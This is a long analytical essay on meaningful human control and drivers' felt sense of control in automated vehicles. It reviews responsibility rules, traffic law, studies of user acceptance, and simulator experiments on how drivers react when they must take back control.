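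Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A driverless taxi could meet both conditions even if its passenger felt no control, provided that it slowed down for cyclists, obeyed the police and stopped when she asked, and that the company had engineers who understood its limits and took responsibility for them. A Level 2 car whose driver felt fully in control could fail both if it did not respond to a hazard and she had misunderstood what it could detect.

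Slade's ride looks like a failure of tracking, because the car drove on despite the cones, the lights and the officers' shouts, which were reasons to stop or turn back. Tracing is harder to judge from outside. Waymo's recall shows that somebody took responsibility for the software afterwards, but it doesn't show whether anyone already understood this weakness.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) refined the tracking condition for automated cars that people can also drive. They order reasons by how close they are to the action, from distant plans such as getting home to immediate intentions such as steering left now. A system might respond well to the distant reasons but not to the immediate ones. This ordering fits the layers of driving decisions and explains how a passenger can have meaningful control without touching anything.

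The theory does not replace an account of autonomy, because it leaves open whose reasons should count. The taxi that goes past the shopping centre tracks human reasons very well, but they are the company's reasons. One could count only relevant reasons and exclude the owner's payment, but deciding which reasons are relevant requires a theory of what the company owes its passengers.

The theory cannot ignore psychology altogether, because tracing requires that someone understand the system, and understanding is a state of mind. Understanding differs from felt control because an examiner can check whether a driver's beliefs about her car are true. A driver's ratings of felt control may still be useful evidence that something is wrong, and George and colleagues used them this way in their simulator study of overtaking.

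### Responsible for what they no longer feel they do

The tracing condition bears directly on a common complaint about driver assistance. As the software does more of the driving, the driver feels less like she is driving, but the law still treats her as the driver when something goes wrong.

The main international rules for Level 2 systems are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), written by a forum that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts. The regulation's introduction states that because such systems only assist, "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". The driver remains responsible even when the system starts a manoeuvre itself.

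The drafters also accepted that such systems might not always comply with every country's traffic rules when changing lanes, and they relied on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. Yet they warn that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving". The driver therefore has to compensate for the system's mistakes but becomes less likely to notice them as the system improves.

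Madeleine Elish called this kind of arrangement a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human protects the technology by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what it did.

Defenders of the present rules can point out that the driver switched the system on and knew she had to supervise it. Criminal and civil law do not generally excuse people because they did not feel they were acting. Courts convict a driver who falls asleep and crashes, even though he felt nothing at the time, because he should have stopped when he became drowsy.

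The comparison with the drowsy driver only partly works. Drowsiness usually comes with warning signs, and the man caused the danger by driving on. A driver using a good lane-centring system may gradually stop paying attention without noticing, and the carmaker built the product that made this likely. This is a reason for the carmaker to share the responsibility. UNECE requires systems to monitor the driver for signs of disengagement, warn her and finally stop the car if she does not respond, but she remains just as responsible if these measures fail.

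The complaint goes too far if it means that responsibility should follow the feeling of control. A passenger who wrongly felt that she was steering a driverless taxi would then share the blame for its crash, and a driver could escape blame by paying so little attention that she no longer felt in control. The complaint is more persuasive when it is about what the driver could do. If the car swerved, it would be unfair to blame her if she had half a second to correct it, whether or not she felt in control, but usually fair if she had ten seconds and was watching a film.

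Lawmakers can deal with this by moving responsibility away from the driver instead of trying to restore the feeling of control. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives while an approved self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge must still take over if the car issues a valid request to do so.

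### Is there a claim to drive?

Someone who dislikes all this might prefer to keep driving. Would she have a right to if automated cars turned out to be much safer?

In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that manual driving should be illegal once driverless vehicles are safer than human drivers. They reason that nobody would allow a robot on the road if it drove as badly as a drunk person, and that human drivers would by then compare just as poorly with driverless vehicles. Human drivers would also, they argue, endanger other people who have not agreed to the risk.

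If automated driving is safer, one person who still drives manually adds little risk, but millions of people doing so add a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manual driving causes one death per 100 million kilometres and automated driving a fifth of that. A woman who drives 10,000 km a year would cause an average of 0.0001 deaths a year if she drove herself and 0.00002 if the car drove. The difference is one death in 12,500 years of driving, and the victim might be the woman herself. Most people accept larger risks for a hobby. But if 40 million people like her chose to drive themselves, about 3,200 more people would die each year.

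Opponents of a ban on manual driving give several reasons, some stronger than others. Driving does give pleasure, but a driver can have that on a private track. Skill is a better reason, because exercising a difficult skill has value beyond the feeling it gives. A car with hidden steering assistance could reproduce that feeling, but a driver who took pride in her cornering would have reason to complain when she found out.

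The most serious worry is domination. If nobody is allowed to drive, everyone depends on the companies that run the software and on the governments that can order trips to be blocked. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving raised a similar concern in 2017. It accepted that highly automated systems might be ethically required if they reduced harm, but it thought a legal duty to use fully automated transport was questionable if it made people mere elements in a network.

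Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2018) suggest that human drivers who share the road with safer automated cars may have a duty either to switch to one or to take extra precautions, such as using a speed limiter. These precautions would reduce the danger to others and, unlike a ban, let people choose whether to drive themselves.

The law offers little support for a right to drive as such. No article of the Charter contains one, and in *Glatzel* the court accepted that a legislature may bar people from driving certain vehicles for road safety. A claim to drive manually looks weak if automated driving is much safer and everyone has another way to travel. The claim is much stronger for a farmer whom no robotaxi will serve, because it rests on her need for mobility and hardly at all on felt control.

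### What binds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act contains a detailed requirement for human oversight, but it applies to vehicles only indirectly. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the EU, an authority must certify it, a procedure called type approval. The AI Act lists the type-approval laws among the product rules to which most of its requirements do not apply directly. Instead, Article 109 obliges the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles.

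One of these is Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it. The Commission must therefore consider these requirements, but a driver cannot use them directly against a carmaker.

The most recent technical rules barely reflect this so far. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the rules for driverless vehicles, which could previously get approval only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. It prepares for lifting this cap, starting with cars that park themselves. Its recitals, which give the reasons for the change, do not mention the AI Act, and the regulation leaves the rule on stop requests unchanged.

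*Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law* (Vellinga, 2019) describes the driver as a central concept of both the Geneva Convention of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968, on which many countries base their traffic laws. The Vienna Convention requires that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle", as quoted by the carmakers' association OICA in *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). *New technologies and old treaties* sets out one reading in which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver. Under that reading, some automated vehicles will have no driver.

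The parties to the Vienna Convention have relaxed this in two steps. Since 2016, they have allowed drivers to transfer driving tasks to systems that meet UN vehicle regulations or that the driver can override or switch off, as the suppliers' association CLEPA explains in *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*.

The second step removed the need for a human driver in some cases. Under Article 34 bis, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), a vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with national law on its operation. This applies only within the country concerned. The accompanying definitions, in the consolidated text published by Overheid.nl (2022), cover operational and tactical functions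 but not the choice of destination.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved a regulation that would require automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore still pending in early December. A separate UN expert group has been drafting a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic.

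None of these provisions regulates felt control, though the rules on attention come closest. The systems that UNECE regulates must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, her eyes are on the road, or both, and the drafters concede that the technology cannot yet directly assess whether her mind is on the driving. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) shows that the draft for automated driving also refers to where a person is looking. A driver who supervises her car properly therefore complies with the rules on driver assistance even if she feels she is doing nothing.

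## Felt control and the acceptance of automated vehicles

A driver who feels she is doing nothing may follow every rule and still decide the system is not worth having. Fernández Llorca and Gómez consider this a general risk because they think people who lack an appropriate sense of agency may not use the technology. Their example comes from a survey about driverless cars. Such surveys often include questions about control, but rarely about the feeling of control a person has while acting.

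### What counts as acceptance

Accepting an automated vehicle can mean approving of it, intending to use it or using it. *Acceptability and Acceptance of Connected Automated Vehicles*, a literature review, uses "acceptability" for attitudes and intentions, while "acceptance" also covers behaviour such as buying the car. Most of the studies it reviews are about acceptability, because few people had tried such vehicles, and those who had mostly did so in experiments.

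People's attitudes to automated vehicles may not match their use of them. A man may think robotaxis are a fine idea but never ride in one because none serves his village. Another may dislike them but take one to work every day because it is cheaper than a taxi with a driver.

Disuse means not using automation that would help. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink list it among six pitfalls of automation, along with misuse. A man whose attention wanders on long motorway trips, but who refuses lane keeping assistance, is probably an example. A woman who switches off adaptive cruise control on an empty country road because she enjoys driving may lose nothing by it, in which case her choice is not disuse. Survey evidence that people are unwilling to use a driverless car is therefore not enough to establish disuse.

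Most surveys measure intention, and they usually rely on one of a few models. In the technology acceptance model, people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. The theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists apply to everything from voting to dieting, can be written as a weighted sum:

$$I = w_A A + w_N N + w_C C$$

Here $I$ is a person's intention to do something, $A$ is her attitude to doing it, $N$ is what she thinks other people expect of her, and $C$ is her perceived behavioural control, meaning how able she feels to do it. Researchers estimate the weights from the survey answers.

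In *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) describe a larger model made specifically for automated vehicles. It draws on 124 earlier studies and has nine main predictors of intention, including safety, enjoyment and social influence. None of these models includes the sense of agency. Perceived behavioural control sounds similar but is a different concept.

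### Four ideas of control

Acceptance surveys use the word "control" for at least four ideas. The statements in the table are invented examples of how a researcher might measure each one.

| Idea | Meaning | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | Feeling in control of one's actions and their effects | "I felt that I was steering the car" |
| Desire for control | Wanting to be in control | "I would rather drive than be driven" |
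| Locus of control | Believing that outcomes depend on oneself (internal) or on luck and circumstances (external) | "A careful driver can avoid nearly all accidents" |
| Perceived behavioural control | Feeling able to do something, such as use the vehicle | "I could easily order and use a robotaxi" |

A retired bus driver might badly miss driving (a strong desire for control), blame most crashes on luck (an external locus of control) and find the robotaxi company's app easy to use (high perceived behavioural control). During the ride, he would probably still have almost no sense of agency over the steering.

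Researchers do not always distinguish these ideas. *Investigating consumer acceptance of autonomous technologies* (2020) starts with the concern that people will resist self-driving cars because they perceive a loss of control. But it reports a fear of being unable to handle the technology, which is closer to low perceived behavioural control. *In Automatic We Trust* (Hegner, Beldad and Brunswick, 2019) asked about concerns over giving up control. These concerns could come from a desire for control, a fear of crashing or both.

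Surveys also have a problem with timing. People have a sense of agency while they act, so someone who has never been in an automated car can only guess how much control she would feel. *Elucidation of user autonomous driving system preference mechanisms* avoids this problem by asking people who had already used assisted or driverless systems whether they intended to continue using them. Researchers could add questions about felt control to such a survey.

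### The survey behind the link to disuse

Fernández Llorca and Gómez take their example of disuse from *What drives the acceptance of autonomous driving* (Nastjuk, Herrkind and colleagues, 2020). Nastjuk and colleagues interviewed people to identify what might affect acceptance, built a model based on the technology acceptance model, and tested it in an online survey of 316 people. They concluded that social influence, system characteristics and individual factors determine whether people accept automated driving.

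Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite a negative correlation between the desire to exert control over driving and the intention to use automated driving. This suggests, unsurprisingly, that people who like being in control are less keen to give it up. But the correlation concerns the desire for control rather than the sense of agency, so it does not show how much control people would feel in the car, or whether feeling more would change their minds.

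Fernández Llorca and Gómez also don't say how large the correlation is. With 316 respondents, a correlation of −0.11 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. But its square is 0.012, so desire for control would account for about 1% of the variation in intention. A correlation of −0.5 would account for 25%.

Other research suggests that any such correlation may be small. In *Acceptance of automated vehicles*, Weigl, Nees and colleagues gave questionnaires on desire for control and on acceptance of self-driving cars to 114 people in Germany and 601 in the United States. They found no meaningful association between the two in either country. The US sample would probably have revealed a correlation as weak as 0.12.

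But Volosin, Kálnay and colleagues (2024), in *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles*, review several studies in which people with a greater need for control were less accepting of automated vehicles. The findings may disagree because the questions differed in how specific they were. Weigl and colleagues used a general measure of the desire for control, and someone who likes to run meetings may not mind giving up the steering. A question about wanting to control the *driving* should predict intention to use an automated vehicle better. But people who insist on driving themselves have more or less said that they do not want a driverless car, so the question would predict intention partly because it almost repeats the question about intention.

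The findings on locus of control are mixed too. Volosin and colleagues cite one study in which people with an external locus of control were more eager to use automated vehicles, apparently because they thought safety depended more on conditions than on the driver's skill. Another study found no effect. Volosin and colleagues included locus of control as a possible predictor in their own survey of 328 people, nearly all from Hungary, but they single out other predictors, mainly attitudes to technology.

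Some people may even want to give up control. Schandl and Hudecek (2024), in *As Long as I Don't Have to Drive Myself*, start from findings that anxious people can be more willing to use automated vehicles, and test whether this is because handing over the driving relieves them. More felt control could make the car less attractive to people who feel this relief.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Control appears to play a larger role in newer surveys. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment*, surveyed 412 people in China and found that "behavioural empowerment" had the strongest direct effect on acceptance, about twice that of cognitive empowerment and 3.2 times that of emotional empowerment. However, they describe behavioural empowerment as a mixture of capability, controllability and tangible benefits, so someone who expects a driverless car to save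 her an hour a day could score fairly high on it without expecting to control anything.

In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed 202 people examples of driving styles, car interiors and screen designs, and asked how typical each was of its intended style. People who found the examples more typical also reported more perceived behavioural control and a stronger intention to use automated vehicles. Pan and colleagues specify that this control means feeling capable of using the vehicle, not keeping physical control of it. A carmaker could presumably increase that feeling with a simpler screen without giving the passenger any greater sense of agency over the steering.

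Aasvik and colleagues found that answers to 14 questions about a shared self-driving bus, on topics such as trust, usefulness, safety and enjoyment, were so closely related that a single "general acceptance factor" could summarise them. If other surveys are like this, a question about control may mostly measure whether respondents like the idea of the vehicle. A strong association between that question and intention to use the vehicle would then be weak evidence that felt control affects intention.

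Their survey also contained an experiment, in which 1,902 people in Norway saw pictures and short descriptions of the bus that varied at random. In this 2022 survey, some people read that a steward would be on board and others that the bus would be fully autonomous. Some saw seats facing the direction of travel and others seats facing other passengers. Neither the steward nor the seats affected acceptance, although earlier researchers had suggested that people dislike facing backwards because it implies less control over how the vehicle drives.

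This is weak evidence against the link, because a picture of a seat may do little to change how much control people imagine having. Still, random assignment avoids the problem that people who already like automated vehicles give favourable answers to every question.

### Experiments on felt control and acceptability

A better way to test the link is to vary how much control people feel while they use a system and see whether they like it more when they feel more in control. Researchers have done this with computer tasks, most of them inspired by aviation.

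In 2018, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues ran two experiments on a system that announced its next action to the operator (*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*). According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, these announcements increased operators' sense of agency and performance and made the system more acceptable.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez would predict this result, but it has two possible explanations. The announcements may have made operators feel more in control, which made them like the system. Or the announcements may have increased felt control and acceptability separately, for example because people like to know what is coming. A train passenger is glad to hear that her stop is next, but not because she feels that she is driving the train.

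Vantrepotte and colleagues had earlier reported a similar result in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*. In their study, an assistance system could choose for the participants and tell them how confident it was in its choice. Participants had a stronger sense of agency and viewed the system more favourably when it told them its confidence.

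In their 2023 experiment, felt control and acceptability did not vary together. Participants briefly saw a cloud of dots moving left or right among other dots, and had to press an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the direction themselves, and on others they had to follow the system's choice. The system's average accuracy was lower than, similar to or higher than the participants'. On half of the trials, the system displayed its confidence in each direction as an explanation.

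Vantrepotte and colleagues measured felt control only by intentional binding, for which participants estimated the delay between each key press and a sound. After each block of trials, participants rated how useful and satisfying the system was. The table shows the averages for the 34 people in the analysis.

| Measure | From least to most reliable system | From no explanation to explanation |
|---|---|---|
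| Binding | Fell from 159 to 127 ms | No significant overall effect |
| Satisfaction | Rose from 38.7 to 74.1 | Rose from 55.3 to 59.6 |
| Usefulness | Rose from 45.1 to 67.0 | Rose from 54.0 to 58.8 |

If binding reflects felt control, participants felt most in control with the system they liked least. Reliability had a much larger effect on satisfaction (35 points) than explanation did (4 points). The abstract reports that explanation increased the sense of agency, but the analysis found no such overall effect. Instead, explanation changed how reliability affected binding. When the system showed its confidence, binding fell from 184 ms with the least reliable system to 121 ms with the most reliable, but reliability made no significant difference when the system did not show it.

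Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into a task when they cannot rely on the system, and that binding reflects this effort. Something similar could happen to a driver whose lane-centring system keeps drifting towards the verge. She has to correct it constantly, so she may feel very much in control yet want to get rid of the system.

They also suggest that acceptability may reflect the experience of control more directly than binding does. This would preserve the link between felt control and acceptance, but they collected no ratings of control to test the suggestion. And if liking a system counted as a sign of feeling in control, the claim that felt control makes people like a system would be true almost by definition.

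A better reason not to rely too much on this result is that, when the system gave no explanation, binding was stronger if the system chose (156 ms) than if participants chose freely (121 ms). In the autopilot experiment by Berberian and colleagues, by contrast, people appeared to feel less control when the computer chose. Either forced choices somehow increased felt control here, or the time estimates reflected something else. The second explanation seems more likely, given the general doubts about binding.

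The experiments therefore don't settle whether felt control makes people accept a system. They suggest that making a system more reliable is a surer way to make people like it than increasing felt control. None measured voluntary use, because participants had to work with the system they were given.

### Having the wheel taken away

Researchers can learn little from questionnaires about why losing control might put a driver off. Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Handing over the keys*, interviewed 12 drivers after two drives of about 12 minutes each in a simulator built around a full-size Volkswagen Polo. In one drive, the car behaved normally. In the other, it took over nine times when a hazard appeared, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time, a tone sounded and the wheel and pedals had no effect for the next 5 to 30 seconds.

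Most of the drivers disliked this. They said that feeling in full control was important to feeling safe and confident, and some wanted to switch the system off so that they could concentrate. Drivers often complained that they did not know why the car had intervened. One wondered, "what did I miss here", and another was annoyed with themselves for not noticing the hazards.

Others did not mind, at least in an emergency. One was relieved when the car avoided somebody who dashed into the road, and another was happy to let go of the controls and wait. One thought everyone should have the technology, "just not me", and several said they would accept it if it clearly improved safety.

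The set-up probably made the experience worse than it would be in a real car. The instructions said that the car might not take over at all, depending on how well participants drove, but it took over nine times regardless. Participants therefore had reason to see each intervention as a criticism, and some of their irritation may have been hurt pride. The sample was also small. Most of the drivers enjoyed driving, and most preferred a manual gearbox.

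Getting control back was also difficult. One driver was "happy again", but most described problems. Another imagined being shaky after a near miss and wondering whether they should be driving at all. These were sudden emergencies, so the interviews do not show what an ordinary Level 3 journey is like, where the car might drive for half an hour before prompting the driver to take over.

The mere possibility of a takeover request could still spoil that half hour. The main attraction of Level 3 is that a backup driver can do something else, but she may not enjoy a film if she keeps listening for the signal. She would then be uneasy because the car might give her control at a bad moment, not because she feels too little control, and a display that made her feel more involved could add to the unease.

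This worry is plausible, but some people seem to relax quickly. Linehan and colleagues cite a study in which participants made a simulated 30-minute commute in an automated car each day for five days. They were generally willing to let the car drive and soon became absorbed in other activities. People may find it easier to give up control for a whole commute than to lose it nine times in 12 minutes.

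### Half a million rides a week

Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect passengers at Levels 4 and 5 to feel the least control. Waymo's ridership suggests that low felt control does not strongly discourage people from using a vehicle. Its passengers do none of the driving, yet in November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). These were trips on city streets, since Waymo had paused its driverless freeway rides by then.

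Ridership is better evidence of acceptance than a survey of intentions, because people have paid for the rides and taken them. It shows that a service can attract many customers who have almost no control over the steering or braking, but it does not show that felt control makes no difference.

Robotaxi passengers have chosen to ride, so ridership figures do not show how many people stay away because they would feel too little control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has a million adults and that 800,000 of them would never enter a car they cannot control. If each of the remaining 200,000 took one ride a week, the company would still sell 200,000 rides a week, which could be enough to fill a fleet of limited size. To find out how many people stay away for this reason, researchers would have to survey people who could easily take a robotaxi but do not, and separate lack of control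 from price, waiting times and fear of a crash.

A passenger's felt control also depends on what she compares the ride with. If she switches from an ordinary taxi to a robotaxi, she mainly loses the chance to ask the driver to slow down, because she did not steer or brake in the taxi either. If she leaves her own car at home, she gives up nearly all her control over the driving. Waymo's total does not distinguish between these two cases, and only the second is a serious test of the link between felt control and acceptance.

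Elliot Slade hardly used Waymo after his ride through the construction zone. Fear for his life would be reason enough to take an Uber instead, so a loss of felt control may not have caused his disuse.

Defenders of the link can also reply that robotaxi passengers still have strategic control. Perhaps this gives them enough sense of agency to be content, even though they do not control the driving itself.

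This reply is reasonable and fits the idea of "decision-level" agency, but it undermines another part of Fernández Llorca and Gómez's argument. If strategic control is what matters for acceptance, a fully automated car can still give its passengers enough felt control. Designers would then have less reason to make passengers feel involved in the steering and more reason to let them change the destination.

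A taxi company could test this by letting some passengers, but not others, change the destination during the trip, while keeping the driving identical. If more passengers in the first group came back, after allowing for how often they had used the option, strategic control would probably matter in its own right.

### Who is likely to be put off, and at which level

The link between felt control and acceptance is most plausible for drivers who enjoy driving and whose assistance system overrules them. This applies mainly to Levels 0 to 2, where people still drive and can often switch the assistance off. Linehan and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers use automation sparingly when they have the choice. Even in these cases, it is hard to tell whether a driver dislikes feeling less control or dislikes a car that interferes for no obvious reason.

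At Level 3, the handover may matter more than how much control the backup driver feels while the car drives itself. She might reject the system because she does not want to take control at short notice, which is almost the opposite of what Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe.

The link between felt control and acceptance looks weak for taxi passengers at Level 4, who never expected to drive and still ride in large numbers. Liao and colleagues report that in many surveys acceptance fell as the level of automation rose, although one group found that people would pay more for full automation than for partial automation. Such surveys cannot show that felt control explains the pattern, because people may also think a fully automated car is more dangerous.

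The link between felt control and acceptance could be stronger for people deciding whether to replace their own car with one that has no steering wheel. One driver in Linehan and colleagues' study asked, "Why would I buy a car to be a passenger?" Waymo's ridership doesn't show how such buyers would decide, because its passengers do not have to give up a car they like driving.

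## Felt control and road safety

A woman who would never buy a car to be a passenger may still use the automation in the car she has. At Levels 1 to 3 she must be ready to take back the driving, and this is where Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect a weak sense of agency to do harm. Their argument about misuse amounts to a chain of events:

1. The automation does part of the driving, and the driver feels less in control.
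2. Because she feels less in control, she monitors the road and the system less.
3. When the system fails or reaches its limits, she takes over late or badly.
4. The car crashes.

Automation could also make the driver inattentive without changing her felt control, for example because nothing has gone wrong for an hour. To show that felt control matters, researchers have to measure it in the same drives as attention or reactions, and few have done so.

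Driving assistance does not always reduce felt control. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 19 men drove a simulator at about 60 km/h until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed. In half of the trials, the system began to brake after 100 ms, whereas drivers in pilot tests needed about 700 ms. Nobody had told the men about the assistance. They rated their control over the car's speed above 5.1 out of 7 both with and without it, probably because the system did what they were about to do anyway.

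The link between felt control and monitoring is mostly an extrapolation. In their 2019 review, Wen and colleagues base it on general attention research, not on studies of drivers who had rated their felt control.

### Late reactions

Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite *Obstacle avoidance under automated steering* (Navarro, François and Mars, 2016) to support the claim that disengaged drivers struggle to resume manual control. In that study, eighteen people drove a simulator with automated steering that followed the road but could not detect obstacles. When an obstacle appeared, they steered around it less effectively than drivers do without automation. They had also been looking further ahead along the road.

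The drivers were therefore still watching the road, but differently. Navarro and colleagues analysed steering and eye movements, and link the change to the drivers' behaviour, specifically their disengagement from the steering task. Fernández Llorca and Gómez, rather than Navarro and colleagues, connected the result to felt control.

Cruise control appears to have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which drivers, especially older ones, took significantly longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control. They suggest that the drivers had not prepared the movement and lost time switching tasks. A driver whose foot is on the floor will brake later than one whose foot is on the accelerator, regardless of how much control either feels.

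Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured when drivers looked at a hazard separately from when they reacted to it. Their 48 participants drove through a simulated town at 30 miles an hour, sometimes manually and sometimes with a Level 2 system that steered and controlled speed but could not detect hazards. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when they first looked at each pedestrian or oncoming car. For the hazards that required action, automation did not significantly change when drivers first looked, but it delayed their first braking or steering. The table gives the average time of that reaction relative to when the hazard developed.

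| Hazard | Manual driving | Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres per second, so it could hit a pedestrian because of these delays. But the instructions may have caused some of the delay. Participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and touching the brake switched it off, so they had a reason to wait until they were sure. Their hands and feet were also further from the controls. Lee and colleagues asked about trust and perceived safety but left those answers out of the paper, and they report no measure of felt control.

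*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites other studies in which drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems did look less at the centre of the road and at safety-critical areas. So automation fairly consistently delays drivers' reactions, but its effect on their attention varies more between studies.

### The system that missed half the hazards

If reliable automation makes drivers inattentive, a less reliable system might keep them alert. Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020), in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, tested this with 48 people in a simulated suburb. The emergency braking system missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms, and then failed in a potentially fatal situation. Drivers with the system that missed hazards were more vigilant and handled the final failure better.

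According to the 2021 paper by Wen and colleagues, the less sensitive system missed half of the potential collisions, yet its drivers completed the course without crashing. Many drivers with the other two systems did not react in time to the hazard their system missed, and crashed.

The simpler explanation is that drivers with the poor system had learned not to rely on it. A supporter of the chain could say instead that they felt more in control because they often had to brake themselves. Fu and colleagues describe their results in terms of vigilance and performance, so the experiment does not favour the explanation based on felt control over the simpler one. They call the cars Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor them, which is closer to Level 2 under SAE's definitions.

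A system that keeps drivers alert can still lead to more crashes than one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each meet 1,000 hazards. The first misses 500, and its alert drivers fail to react to 1% of those, so there are five crashes. The second misses only ten, and its inattentive drivers fail to react to 40% of those, so there are four.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

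*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Of these, 76 supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car, which then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

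A camera or steering-wheel sensor would have registered these drivers as monitoring, but they apparently did not understand that they had to act. Victor and colleagues explain this as a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers thought the car would deal with the object. Some of them crashed even though they had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility.

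The drivers rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7, according to a chart by one of the researchers (Ljung Aust, 2020, *How do we know the driver is in the loop*). Trust and felt control could both have contributed to the crashes. A driver might think "the car will brake" because she has watched it drive well for half an hour, or because she no longer feels that braking is up to her. Researchers could tell these reasons apart only by asking drivers separately about control.

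### Faster reactions and felt control in the Delft study

George and colleagues asked about control in their simulator study of overtaking. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way country road where other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so participants had to keep pulling out to overtake and returning to their lane before oncoming vehicles arrived.

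Each participant drove once manually and eight times with automation. Four automated runs used shared control and four used traded control. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, a light push, and gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for a second. In every automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them. The participants knew that it might make such errors and that they had to intervene.

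| Measure | Result under shared control, compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer, so safer |
| Strongest push on the wheel | Weaker |
| Number of takeovers | Higher |
| Conflict over steering, smoothness of the path | No significant difference |
| Ratings of sufficient control, safety and trust | Higher |
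| Rating of responsibility | No significant difference |

Drivers felt more in control and reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, as the chain predicts. But the two modes also differed physically, since drivers under shared control were continuously correcting the automation. George and colleagues also detected reactions differently in the two modes. They used the moment when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's under shared control, and the moment when authority passed to the driver under traded control. This may explain some of the difference in speed.

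When they related ratings to reactions across the runs, they found the opposite of what they had expected. Slower reactions went with *higher* ratings of sufficient control (a coefficient of 0.24, p = 0.014). This seems to contradict the comparison between modes, but the analysis adjusted for the mode, so both can be true. In an invented example, each mode has two runs:

| Mode | Quicker run | Slower run |
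|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 0.6 s, control rated 7 | 0.8 s, control rated 8 |
| Traded control | 1.4 s, control rated 5 | 1.6 s, control rated 6 |

Shared control is quicker and gets higher ratings, yet within each mode the driver feels more in control on the slower run.

George and colleagues consider whether drivers who felt in control became complacent and so reacted late. They think the comparison between modes contradicts this, because shared control had both higher ratings of felt control and faster reactions. But the comparison does not rule it out, because complacency could slow drivers within each mode while the constant contact of shared control speeds them up overall.

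Their other explanation is that the reaction came first and influenced felt control. A driver who reacts early needs only a small correction, while one who reacts late needs a large one, which may leave a stronger impression of having been in control. This is at least as plausible, because participants gave their ratings after the run. It also fits an exploratory result that, under shared control, drivers who had fought the automation more tended to rate their control higher. It fits less well with the drivers' comments that resistance from the car reduced their felt control.

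A third possibility is that the result arose by chance. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result as strong as this. They also found no link between ratings of control and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. The study gives some reason to keep drivers physically involved in steering, but it does not show that feeling in control makes them react sooner.

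### Boredom, trust and confusion about the mode

Late takeovers have several possible causes besides low felt control. One is that vigilance declines when people watch for rare events. Lee and colleagues cite a 40-minute study in which drivers pressed a button when they noticed a hazard. Overall, drivers did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving manually, but their performance declined faster with automation. If the car worked the same way throughout, the driver's share of control stayed the same too, so boredom or fatigue is a more natural explanation for the decline than low felt control.

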